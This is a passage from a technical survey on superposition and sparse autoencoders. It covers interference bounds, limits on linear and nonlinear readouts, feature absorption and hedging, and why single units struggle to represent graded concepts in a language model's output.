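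Shi and colleagues derive it from a table of all the overlaps, with m rows and m columns. Each diagonal entry is a direction's overlap with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to m. A table like this has m eigenvalues, numbers that describe how much it stretches space along its main axes. Two facts about them are enough for the proof. They add up to the same total as the diagonal, and their squares add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries. Because the directions lie in a d-dimensional space, at most d of the eigenvalues are non-zero. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total are smallest when the numbers are equal, which makes each one m/d. Therefore

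sum of all squared entries ≥ d × (m/d)² = m²/d

Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives

average squared overlap ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 0.000243. Its square root is about 1/64, or 1/√d, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. This value hardly depends on the number of features, so a billion features could also have a typical overlap of about 1/64. Halving the overlap would take four times as many dimensions.

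An overlap of 1/64 is harmless by itself. But some feature must overlap the others by at least this much on average, so the 64 features that overlap it most have overlaps adding up to about 1 or more, ignoring signs. If those overlaps have the same sign and all 64 features are fully active, a silent feature reads as fully active:

64 × 1/64 = 1

If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels, and the total is typically √64 × 1/64 = 1/8. The dispute over whether readings fail is largely about which of these calculations describes real inputs.

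Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, construct sets of directions whose overlaps are close to the minimum, all within a constant factor of 1/√d. Random directions have a somewhat larger maximum overlap. Among a million of them in 4,096 dimensions, the worst pair would overlap by about 0.11, seven times the typical amount. The same paper shows why training would lead to such overlaps. When inputs are sparse enough, an autoencoder with a cubic activation function can reduce its average error roughly d² times as much with overlapping directions as with perpendicular ones.

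### What a linear readout can guarantee

The calculation above assumes that each feature is read along the direction the network uses to write it, but an analyst can choose a different one. If "cat" and "happy" have directions 60 degrees apart, reading "cat" along a vector perpendicular to "happy" removes the interference from "happy". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and each readout vector is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction, yet every reading is accurate. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout vector and the other features' directions, so two features can have similar directions without interfering harmfully.

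Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if linear readouts are to work on every input with at most k active features. Each strength can be anywhere from −1 to 1, each reading must be within ε of the true strength, and the designer may choose both the directions and the readout vectors. They prove that the layer needs at least

d ≥ constant × (k² / log k) × log(m/k)

where the constant depends on ε. Random directions achieve about k² log m, which is nearly as good. If the decoder need not be linear, classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

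The total number of features m appears only inside a logarithm, so even a linear readout can work with exponentially many stored features. The required number of dimensions grows much faster with k, the number of features active at once. For a million features with 100 active, the formulas give about 20,000 dimensions for linear readouts and 920 for nonlinear decoding, ignoring constants.

The proof of the lower bound doesn't cover this example, because it requires the tolerance ε to be larger than k^1.5 × √5 / √m, which is 2.24 here. At a tolerance of ½, the proof covers up to 36 active features out of a million, and at 36 the two formulas give about 3,700 and 370 dimensions. It also covers 100 active features out of 100 million, where the formulas give about 30,000 and 1,380.

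The argument behind the Welch bound gives a lower limit on the number of dimensions, d, with no unknown constant. It applies even when the readout vectors differ from the feature directions, because the table of readings still has at most d independent rows. With 9,900 dimensions and a million features, the minimum typical overlap is 0.01. The analyst could halve every overlap by scaling the readings so that a fully active feature reads ½, the lowest value the tolerance allows. But 100 active features could still raise an inactive feature's reading to 100 × 0.005 = ½. Any linear readout that handles 100 active features out of a million therefore needs at least about 9,900 dimensions.

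At a width of 4,096, the same calculation shows that no linear readout works on every combination of 65 active features. With the constants that Garg and colleagues derive, random directions are guaranteed to work for only four. The best possible guarantee for every input is therefore between 4 and 64 active features.

### Why the cost grows with the square

The proof of the lower bound uses a table in which row i, column j holds the reading of feature i when only feature j is active, at full strength. If every reading were perfect, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

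Suppose some row i has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. At least k of these entries have the same sign. An input that activates exactly k of the corresponding same-sign features would give feature i a reading larger than k × ε/k = ε in size, even though feature i is absent. An accurate readout therefore can't have such a row, and the rest of the proof shows that such a row must exist when there are too few dimensions.

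Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. The number needed grows roughly as one over the square of the largest entry off the diagonal. The table of readings has at most d independent rows, so if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features includes a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. For a million features with 36 active and a tolerance of ½, a group of about 6,900 is large enough, and the pair interferes by more than 1/72.

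The features form a graph, with a dot for each feature and a line between each pair that interferes. Every group of 6,900 dots contains at least one line, and Turán's theorem gives the fewest lines such a graph can have. That minimum corresponds to an average of 2k large entries per row, so some row has at least 2k, as the proof requires. The k² in the result comes from applying Alon's theorem to entries of size ε/k.

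Garg and colleagues extend the result to features that are either present or absent, where the readout only has to distinguish the two cases. They also show that adding an offset and a ReLU to a linear readout doesn't change how the number of dimensions needed grows, since neither can reverse the order of two readings. A ReLU can still reduce that number by a constant factor, as it does for the three features in a plane. The encoder of a standard SAE is this kind of readout, so the same limit applies to its units.

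### What typical inputs need

The theorem requires accurate readings on every combination of k features, but most of those combinations may never occur in a network. Vompa (2026, *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*) calculates what accurate readings require for one combination at a time. Vompa fixes the set of active features, then chooses all the directions at random. Each active feature adds an error of about 1/√d, with a random sign, to an inactive feature's reading. The typical total error is then √(k/d), compared with k/√d if all the signs agree.

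The chance that a particular reading is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−dε²/2k), which falls very quickly as d increases. Multiplying by m covers all the features at once. If the chance of any error among them is to be at most δ, and there is no other noise, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

With a million features, a tolerance of ½ and a failure chance of 1 per cent, this comes to about 153 dimensions for each active feature. A layer of width 4,096 can therefore handle 26 active features, and handling 100 needs about 15,300 dimensions. With random directions, the method of Garg and colleagues would need 2.2 million dimensions to guarantee accurate readings on every input with 100 active features, which is more than the one million needed to give every feature its own dimension.

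For a layer that meets Vompa's conditions, this nearly proves that approximately monosemantic units exist. The result covers even the unit with the largest error on each input. The figure of 26 is slightly too low because the formula overestimates the chance of large errors. Vompa also used a normal distribution to estimate failure rates, and in simulations with up to 4,096 features, the estimates became accurate as failures became rare. By that estimate, the limit at width 4,096 is about 31.

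Readings can also fail on typical inputs if too many features are active. With 100 active at width 4,096, the typical error is √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16, and about 690 of a million inactive features would read above ½ by chance. Whether readings from a real layer are reliable therefore depends heavily on how many features are active on an ordinary token. SAEs don't provide an independent count, because the researcher's choice of sparsity penalty largely determines how many of their units fire.

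### Decoders that subtract what they find

A decoder can do better than a linear readout by removing interference. When only feature 1 of the five features in a regular pentagon is active, a linear readout also gives a false reading for each of the other four. Matching pursuit picks the strongest reading, subtracts that feature's contribution from h, and reads again. Here nothing remains after the first subtraction, so all four false readings disappear. Basis pursuit, the method behind the k log(m/k) result, instead finds the combination of features that reproduces h with the smallest total strength.

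*Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares a sparse decoder with a linear one on a network trained to predict labels that depend on a few hidden features. Given the right directions, the sparse decoder recovered the features almost perfectly. The best linear decoder explained a share of their variance roughly equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that share would be about 0.4 per cent.

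This is consistent with Vompa's result that 26 active features are readable at that width, because the two results count errors differently. With 26 features active, a silent feature typically has a reading of about 0.08, and a threshold of ½ removes it. But a measure based on variance adds up the squares of a million such errors, which come to about 6,300, compared with 26 for the true signal. A low score for a linear decoder therefore doesn't show that the features are unreadable.

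*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports a proof that simple SAE encoders can't match the best sparse decoders, and suggests using encoders with more layers. Vompa tried iterative encoders on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Replacing the true activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss, originally 1.98, by 0.100 with an ordinary one-step encoder, but by only 0.041 with matching pursuit. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the estimates together, raised it by up to 0.132. In an image model, both iterative methods improved on the ordinary encoder. Better decoding can improve reconstruction, but these tests don't show whether the resulting units have clearer meanings.

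The limit also depends on what is reading the features. The next layer of a network can only compute weighted sums, add offsets and apply activation functions. If an analyst needs a slow search to find a feature, the next layer probably can't use it directly, though a network could in principle carry out an iterative search over several layers.

### A ceiling for every decoder

No decoder, however slow, can recover every combination of more than about d/2 features. Any d + 1 directions in a d-dimensional space are linearly dependent, which means that some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero:

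c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₍d₊₁₎w₍d₊₁₎ = 0

Moving about half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two sets of features that produce the same activation. In 4,096 dimensions, one set has 2,049 features and the other has 2,048. If the weights are scaled so that the largest is 1 in size, the strength of the feature with that weight differs by 1 between the two inputs, so any reading of that feature is wrong by at least ½ on one of them.

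The smallest interesting case is the three features in a plane, whose directions add up to zero. This means w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so features 1 and 2 at full strength look the same as feature 3 at strength −1. If strengths can't be negative, the two sets may be unequal in size, and one may be empty, but together they still involve at most d + 1 features.

This proves one version of the impossibility claim. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, and inputs can combine them freely, every choice of units for those features fails on some input at any tolerance below ½. But this is weak evidence about real networks, because the failures may require thousands of active features with precisely matched strengths. The limit on linear readouts is more worrying because, at width 4,096, it applies to some combinations of only 65 active features.

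### Computing with overlapping features

Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they store, such as "a question in French" from "question" and "French". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. They consider a network that can combine any list of feature pairs, given the right weights. Specifying an ordered list of m′ pairs takes about m′ log m′ bits, while the weights between two layers of n neurons hold about n² bits if each weight has fixed precision. Therefore n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with n. For 4,096 neurons, the limit on computed features is roughly two million, ignoring constants.

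A network may compute far fewer features than it could store, which would make its units easier to catalogue. But the bound applies to networks that must be able to compute every possible list of features. Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one particular list can sometimes be much smaller.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct such a network for the list of all pairs. Each neuron adds up a random selection of features and subtracts 1 before applying a ReLU. For example, one neuron might compute

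ReLU(French + question + recipe − 1)

which is 1 if any two of the three features are present and 2 if all three are. To find out whether a text is a question in French, average all the neurons that include both "French" and "question". If the text is also a recipe, a few of these neurons read too high, but most of them don't include "recipe", so the average stays near 1. No neuron has a single meaning, but the average of the right group does.

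The same paper proves that all the pairs are also readable in wide enough networks with random weights. An analyst who reads "a question in French" from a trained network may therefore have found something that no later layer uses, a by-product of how the network is wired.

Errors can build up when one layer's output is the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues show that even when a threshold separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the gap between the two groups may be too small for the next layer to combine that feature with another. Their deep networks therefore alternate computing layers with layers that clean up the errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width d can imitate a circuit of width d^1.5, or about 262,000 for d = 4,096. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this with Adler and Shavit's construction, which gets close to d² by applying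 a threshold after each stage.

These constructions suggest that a network that computes reliably over many layers must keep interference low on the inputs it handles well, and an analyst's readings on those inputs should be fairly clean too. They don't show how real networks do this. The logarithmic factors alone can be enormous. According to Shi and colleagues, the factor in one of Hänni and colleagues' results is about 25 billion for a million features.

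*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more usable figures for typical inputs. Its model stores on/off features along random directions, activates k of them at random, and uses one layer of threshold units to compute every pair. For a million features with 100 active, its formulas require between about 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions, with the lower figures for thresholds tuned to the task. Vompa's figure for reading the features alone is 15,300.

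The answer also depends on the definition of success. Making the average number of errors approach zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct on nearly all inputs, because different pairs share features. If "French" has a high false reading on some input, every pair that includes "French" is at risk. Almost all inputs can therefore have no errors while a few have very many, so a low average error rate across units doesn't mean that errors occur one at a time.

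### Do real inputs produce the bad combinations?

The theorems prove that some combinations of feature strengths make readings fail, but they don't prove that any text or image produces those combinations. Many combinations are impossible, and training can arrange the directions so that the worst overlaps are between features that rarely occur together.

Vompa's calculation assumes that feature directions are random and that which features are active doesn't depend on those directions. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to language models is speculative. But features in real text are strongly correlated, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that interference strengthens the correct readings. For example, if "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, each makes the other easier to read in the many texts that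 mention both.

This arrangement makes errors on unusual inputs more likely. In a text about Christmas in July, the "December" reading would be too high. The errors would also tend to add up, because related features overlap with the same sign. If a text about a ski resort activates ten winter features, and each overlaps "snow" by 0.06, then "snow" reads 0.6 even if the text says there is no snow. Vompa's formula gives this a very low probability, but it could be common in ordinary text.

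The clearest evidence that inputs can produce bad combinations comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. They trained small networks to choose among more classes than the networks had dimensions, then used the overlaps between the classes' directions to calculate the most damaging small changes to the inputs. A standard attack, which searches for damaging changes without using that calculation, found almost the same ones. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90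 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random changes.

As the arrangement of directions in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5 to 98 per cent. Attacks on larger image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output had the structure the theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though it isn't the only possible cause. Their features are the output classes, whose directions anyone can read from the weights, so they have not shown that units deeper in a network fail the same way.

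In these attacks, the network's own readings of its features are wrong. When a unit labelled "dog" fires on an altered picture of a cat, the network also outputs "dog", so an analyst can still use the label to predict the network's output, but not to tell what is in the picture.

Nobody has shown how often ordinary text produces such combinations in language models. Finding out would require a list of the features a model actually uses and a record of which ones are active together. Researchers usually make that record with an SAE, but its encoder has the same limit on linear readouts, so it would be least reliable on the combinations they need to count.

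## The cost of keeping each unit to one meaning

SAE training doesn't reward single meanings, so an SAE can end up with units that mix several concepts even in a layer where a linear readout would recover every feature perfectly. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) ask how much accuracy or sparsity an SAE must lose if every unit has to stand for a single concept.

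### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

They describe an SAE by three quantities:

- The rate, R, is the average number of units active on an input.
- The distortion, D, is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction.
- The polysemanticity, P, is the average of 1 − cos²θ over all units, where θ is the angle between a unit's direction and the nearest concept's direction.

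A unit that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to P, while a unit halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 1 − cos²45° = ½. Calculating P requires the true concept directions, which nobody knows for a language model, so the theory applies to artificial data.

Suppose a layer stores two concepts, A and B, along perpendicular directions a and b of length one. Both concepts are present on 19 per cent of inputs, A alone is present on 1 per cent, and neither is present on the other 80 per cent. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

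| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for A | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| One unit for A and one for B | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| One bundled unit for A and B | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The bundled unit fires when both concepts are present and adds a + b to the reconstruction, so one active unit reconstructs those activations exactly. When A is present alone, the unit is inactive and the reconstruction omits a, which gives a squared error of 1. This happens on 1 per cent of inputs.

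An analyst who looks at the inputs that activate the bundled unit will find A in all of them. If they label the unit "A", the label's breakdown regime is the 1 per cent of inputs where A occurs alone. On all other inputs, A and B are either both present or both absent, so no test on those inputs could reveal the mistake. The label "A and B" would predict the unit's activity correctly, but the dictionary would still have no unit that detects A when it occurs alone.

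### What the theorems prove

The first theorem is that requiring less polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest rate achievable at a given distortion, or the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the SAEs with P below 0.1 are a subset of those with P below 0.5, and the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. The theorem needs no assumptions about the concepts, but it doesn't show that the requirement ever raises the lowest achievable rate or distortion. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that for some data it raises neither, although they also write that greater monosemanticity is "never a free lunch".

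The second result says how large the cost is. For a dictionary whose units each have one meaning,

D + R = average number of concepts present

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.39. Each concept that is present either activates its unit, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. The law leaves out units that fire when their concept is absent, since a false activation would add 1 to both the rate and the squared error. The law does not apply to the bundled unit, because a single activation of that unit reconstructs two concepts.

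Suppose the most accurate SAE within some rate budget mixes concepts, and every single-meaning dictionary that is at least as accurate exceeds the budget. The law gives such a dictionary's rate as the average number of concepts present minus its own distortion. For example, with a budget of 0.19, the bundled unit has a distortion of 0.01. The only single-meaning dictionary at least as accurate has a unit for each concept and a rate of 0.39, so giving each unit one meaning more than doubles the rate.

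Whether training favours the bundled unit depends on the sparsity penalty. If the penalty is λ for each active unit, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.19λ for the bundled unit and 0.39λ for the separate units, so the bundled unit has the lower loss whenever λ is greater than 0.05. In a toy experiment with four concepts and three units, Mencattini and colleagues started an SAE with units that each had nearly one meaning, and training turned them into mixtures as the distortion fell.

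The law assumes that concepts are perpendicular and either absent or present at strength 1, and that the reconstruction includes each concept either fully or not at all. A real SAE can include part of a concept. If the bundled unit fired weakly when A was alone, it could add half of a and half of b, for a squared error of ½ instead of 1. The distortion would fall to 0.005 and the rate would rise to 0.20, but the unit would still misrepresent those inputs. Mencattini and colleagues also found the tradeoff in simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions can't all be perpendicular.

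### When concepts occur together

With three concepts and only two units, a single-meaning dictionary has to leave one out. Suppose it has units for B and C. Replacing the B unit with a bundle of A and B recovers A whenever the two occur together, but loses B whenever it occurs without A. If both units can be active at once, the bundle therefore reduces distortion when

probability of A and B together > probability of B without A

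The bundle wins only if A is present on more than half of the inputs that contain B. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixed units come from concepts occurring together, which is different from being correlated. For example, if A, B and C are independent and each is present on 60 per cent of inputs, they are uncorrelated, but the bundle wins. If A is present on 1 per cent of all inputs and 40 per cent of those with B, the two are strongly correlated, but the bundle loses.

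The distinction matters less when concepts are rare, as most concepts in a language model probably are. A rare concept can appear in more than half of B's inputs only if it is strongly correlated with B.

### Testing the scores researchers use

Nobody can calculate P for a real language model, so researchers use substitute scores. Mencattini and colleagues argue that if one SAE is both sparser and more accurate than another, a good score should rate it as at least as polysemantic. They tested nine scores from *SAEBench* (2025) on SAEs for the language model Gemma, and counted how often each score ranked a pair of SAEs in the wrong order. Guessing would get half the pairs wrong.

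For SAEs that keep a fixed number of units active, the best score was sparse probing, which measures how well a few units identify a named concept. It was wrong on 35 per cent of the pairs. Automated interpretability, which uses a language model to describe and test units, was wrong on 89 per cent. For SAEs with a ReLU, eight of the nine scores did worse than guessing. Sparse probing was wrong on 71 per cent of the pairs and automated interpretability on 99 per cent.

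This is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because the theorem limits the best SAE possible at each rate and distortion, but the test compares individual SAEs, and a badly trained one can be worse than another in all three respects. Also, a high score for automated interpretability is supposed to mean less polysemanticity, so the test has to reverse that score first. Mencattini and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If they didn't, being wrong on 99 per cent of pairs would be almost perfect agreement.

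*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) makes a more direct check by training SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known feature directions. Shi and colleagues report sparse probing accuracies above 0.99 for SAEs whose average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Sparse probing, the score that did best for one kind of SAE in the earlier test, can therefore miss large differences in how well SAEs recover features.

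### Absorption

An SAE with two units can beat all three dictionaries in the A and B example. One unit adds a + b when both concepts are present, and the other adds a when A is alone. The distortion is 0 and the rate is 0.20, about half that of separate units for A and B. But the unit that seems to represent A is inactive on 19 of every 20 inputs that contain A.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure absorption. It can happen when a specific concept always occurs with a more general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. The unit for the specific concept then includes the general concept's direction, and the general unit does not activate when the specific concept is present.

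They prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without affecting the reconstruction. Let t be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and define the two units by

z₁ = ReLU((a − tb) · h), with direction a

z₂ = ReLU(b · h), with direction b + ta

When only A is present, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which rebuilds a. When both are present, z₁ = 1 − t and z₂ = 1, which gives

(1 − t)a + (b + ta) = a + b

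The reconstruction is perfect for every t. With the frequencies in the example, the average sum of the z's is 0.19(2 − t) + 0.01, which falls from 0.39 without absorption to 0.20 with full absorption. Directions are usually fixed at length one, which makes the second unit's activation larger, but full absorption still reduces the average sum to about 0.28. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reach full absorption.

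In toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four units on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the general feature's unit stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, an effect called absorption. If the general feature varied in strength, its unit sometimes still fired weakly, with an activation of 0.22 when the true strength was 1. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that limit the number of active units instead of using a sparsity penalty, because it frees a unit to represent something else.

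Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. One SAE unit for Gemma 2 2B fires on words that start with S, and scores 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A unit for the word "short" fires instead.

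The "short" unit's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main "starts with S" unit's does, but the "short" unit fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, while setting any other unit to zero had little effect. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" unit's direction, setting that unit to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information in the "short" unit, but an analyst watching only the "starts with S" unit would have missed it.

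Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Shi and colleagues report that the average absorption rate reached about 35 per cent among words whose first letter a linear readout identified correctly. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, which may help explain why sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

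The measure counts only cases where the main unit is completely inactive and one other unit clearly takes its place, so it probably misses some absorption. It also depends on hand-chosen thresholds and covers only first letters. But "short" is a common word, so these failures don't require the unusual combinations of features that cause the worst interference.

Units can also be silent for other reasons. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network and found 22 features whose directions closely matched a unit's. In a well-trained SAE, the matching unit never fired for two of the features, and in a poor one it never fired for 17. One cause is that networks can store two features in opposite directions. A unit pointing in one of those directions fires for one feature, and its ReLU keeps it silent for the other. The usual way of comparing directions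 ignores the sign, so it counts the unit as a match for both.

### Hedging

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but makes hedging more likely, a failure in which an SAE with too few units mixes correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this happens because reconstructing several features roughly can give a smaller squared error than reconstructing one exactly.

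The simplest example has one unit and two perpendicular features. The first feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs. The second occurs only alongside the first, on 5 per cent of all inputs. A unit for the first feature alone would have a distortion of 0.05. Tilting the unit's direction about 13 degrees towards the second feature reduces this to about 0.038. The trained unit's direction was tilted by roughly this amount, with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

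A larger sparsity penalty didn't help, because including the second feature, which never occurred without the first, didn't make the unit fire more often. The unit's direction contained a negative amount of the second feature when the two tended to occur apart, and none of it when they were independent.

Mencattini and colleagues' model would predict a clean unit in the 25 per cent example, because fully bundling both features would give a distortion of 0.20. The model allows only all-or-nothing combinations, so it can't account for the milder mixing in this example. Real SAEs therefore probably mix concepts more often than the model's bundling rule predicts.

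To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old units had contained parts of the features that the new units represent, the old units' directions should change as those parts move to the new ones. The researchers subtracted the change expected by chance and compared the result with an SAE given the same extra training but no new units. They found hedging at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 units, and much more at 4,096 and below.

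In another SAE they added just one unit, which came to represent links to stylesheets in web pages. The old unit that lost most of this direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links and for other things. The label "rel" would have been nearly right for the old unit, but part of its direction was specific to stylesheets.

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so changing the size alone is unlikely to eliminate both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small dictionary inside a series of larger ones, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. The two errors push a general unit in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by adjusting how much each inner dictionary counts in training. In a toy model with four features, this gave almost perfect units. In Gemma 2 2B, it improved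 several scores over both standard and ordinary matryoshka SAEs but didn't eliminate either problem.

SAEs don't always hedge. In the toy experiments, an SAE with a unit for every feature recovered features that were correlated but could each occur alone. But Chanin and colleagues think an SAE for a language model almost certainly has fewer units than the model has features.

### Gains in robustness

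Rate and distortion measure how efficiently an SAE describes activations. Units that do this less efficiently may still be more useful for other tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained an image network without labels and then trained simple linear classifiers on its units. They compared the original units with those of an SAE and with those of a second network that allowed only non-negative activations, which makes units respond to fewer kinds of image. On ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 categories, the classifiers had these accuracies:

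| Units | Correct training labels | 90% wrong training labels | Correct labels, noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 66.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| SAE | 66.1% | 45.7% | 30.7% |
| Non-negative network | 66.8% | 48.1% | 33.3% |

The more monosemantic units reduced accuracy little or not at all when the training labels were correct, and raised it a lot when most labels were wrong. The gains on altered images were much smaller. On sketches, for example, accuracy rose from 23.5 per cent to 24.4 with the SAE and 25.2 with the non-negative network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-separated features make a classifier less likely to fit errors in its training labels, and they support this with an analysis of a toy model.

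These units were only somewhat monosemantic. On average, about 7 per cent of the images that activated an SAE unit belonged to the unit's most common category. The figure was about 12 per cent for the non-negative network and 1 per cent for the original network, which is the level expected by chance. A unit that responded only to stripes would also score low, because many categories have stripes. Both methods also make activations sparser, which may account for some of the gain.

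Shi and colleagues describe contrary evidence from language models. In one comparison, classifiers built on SAE units did worse on average than ordinary linear classifiers when labels were noisy, examples were scarce or the test data differed from the training data. The image results show that a network can have single-meaning units without becoming less useful, but the benefit doesn't seem to be general.

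### A cost to the SAE or a limit on the network

Despite the tradeoff, every layer that the law covers has a choice of units that stays interpretable on all inputs, because the law assumes that concepts are perpendicular. In the A and B example, the readout a · h equals 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, including on the 1 per cent of inputs where the bundled unit fails. The readout b · h does the same for B. The tradeoff comes from requiring an SAE to rebuild the activation with few active units.

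An analyst can avoid this problem by accepting more active units, or by training a linear readout for each concept. In the first-letter experiments, linear readouts trained on labelled words had higher average accuracy than any SAE, so the activations did contain the first-letter information. But training a readout requires knowing which concept to look for, and researchers use SAEs largely to find concepts they haven't thought of.

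Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not the SAE's design. This holds for an SAE that is already as good as possible. Existing SAEs may not be, so better designs could still improve all three.

Interference limits the network itself, and allowing more active units doesn't help when features cancel out. A network can mix concepts even when it has room for all of them. In toy networks that Shi and colleagues describe, random starting weights assigned several features to the same neuron, and training left them there.

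It can be hard to tell whether the SAE or the network has combined two concepts. If a network stores "Christmas" and "December" in similar directions, an SAE unit that combines them would count as an error against a list of concepts in the data, but it could describe the network accurately. Shi and colleagues point out that good reconstruction can't distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them takes separate evidence about how the network represents the two concepts, such as whether later layers ever use one without the other.

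## Concepts that do not fit on a single direction

Even an SAE that avoided absorption and hedging and recovered exactly the directions a network uses could have units that are hard to interpret, because a single direction can change the network's output in only a limited number of ways. This limit is clearest in a one-layer network like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, where only a rescaling step separates the units from the output.

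### What one unit can do to the next word

A language model gives each token a score, called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. In a one-layer network, a unit with activation z adds z times a fixed list of numbers to the logits. Suppose the list contains a for token A and b for token B, and the rest of the network contributes a₀ and b₀. Then, ignoring the rescaling,

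P(A) / P(B) = exp((a₀ − b₀) + z(a − b))

As z grows, this ratio keeps rising if a is greater than b and keeps falling if a is less than b, so it cannot rise and then fall.

This causes no trouble for a concept that is either present or absent. Suppose one of three tokens always follows a closing paragraph tag in a web page, with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A unit that adds 20, 18.75 and 18.05 to their logits reproduces those probabilities, as long as the rest of the network adds little to the logits.

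A concept that varies by degree is harder. Suppose many texts contain the words "The temperature that day was", followed by "cold", "mild" or "hot", and that z measures the temperature exactly. "Mild" should become more likely as z rises and then less likely. One unit can manage this if the rest of the network supplies suitable starting values, as in these logits:

cold: 0

mild: 2z − 4

hot: 4z − 16

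"Cold" has a probability of 98 per cent at z = 0, "mild" has 96 per cent at z = 4, and "hot" has 98 per cent at z = 8. As z increases, the probability of "mild" keeps rising relative to that of "cold" and keeps falling relative to that of "hot", so overall it rises and then falls. Without the starting values, the same word would be the most likely at every temperature above zero.

Suppose that writers also use a fourth word, "recorded", 10 per cent of the time at every temperature. The ratio of "mild" to "recorded" should then rise and fall as the temperature increases, which one unit can't produce. If "recorded" has a fixed logit of 2, its probability is about right at z = 4. But at z = 8 the logit of "mild" is 12, so the network makes "recorded" about 22,000 times less likely than "mild", when it should be several times more likely.

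Adding a second unit helps. Let the first unit's activation z₁ equal the temperature T, and let the second be z₂ = ReLU(T − 4), which is zero until the weather is mild. The logits could then be

cold: 4 − 2z₁

mild: −4 + 2z₁ − 4z₂

hot: −12 + 2z₁

recorded: 1.8

"Recorded" now has a probability of 10 per cent at T = 0, 4 and 8, and the right word is the most likely at all three. But at T = 2, the probability of "recorded" rises to 75 per cent. To fix that, the network would need more units, each correcting the curve over a short range of temperatures.

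The second unit's strongest examples are the hottest days, so an analyst might label it "hot weather". The unit does detect warm weather, but its only effect is to make "mild" less likely, which makes sense only to someone who knows what the first unit does. Both activations can be described exactly, so err(x) can be zero on every input, even though each unit is a piece of a curve that the network is fitting.

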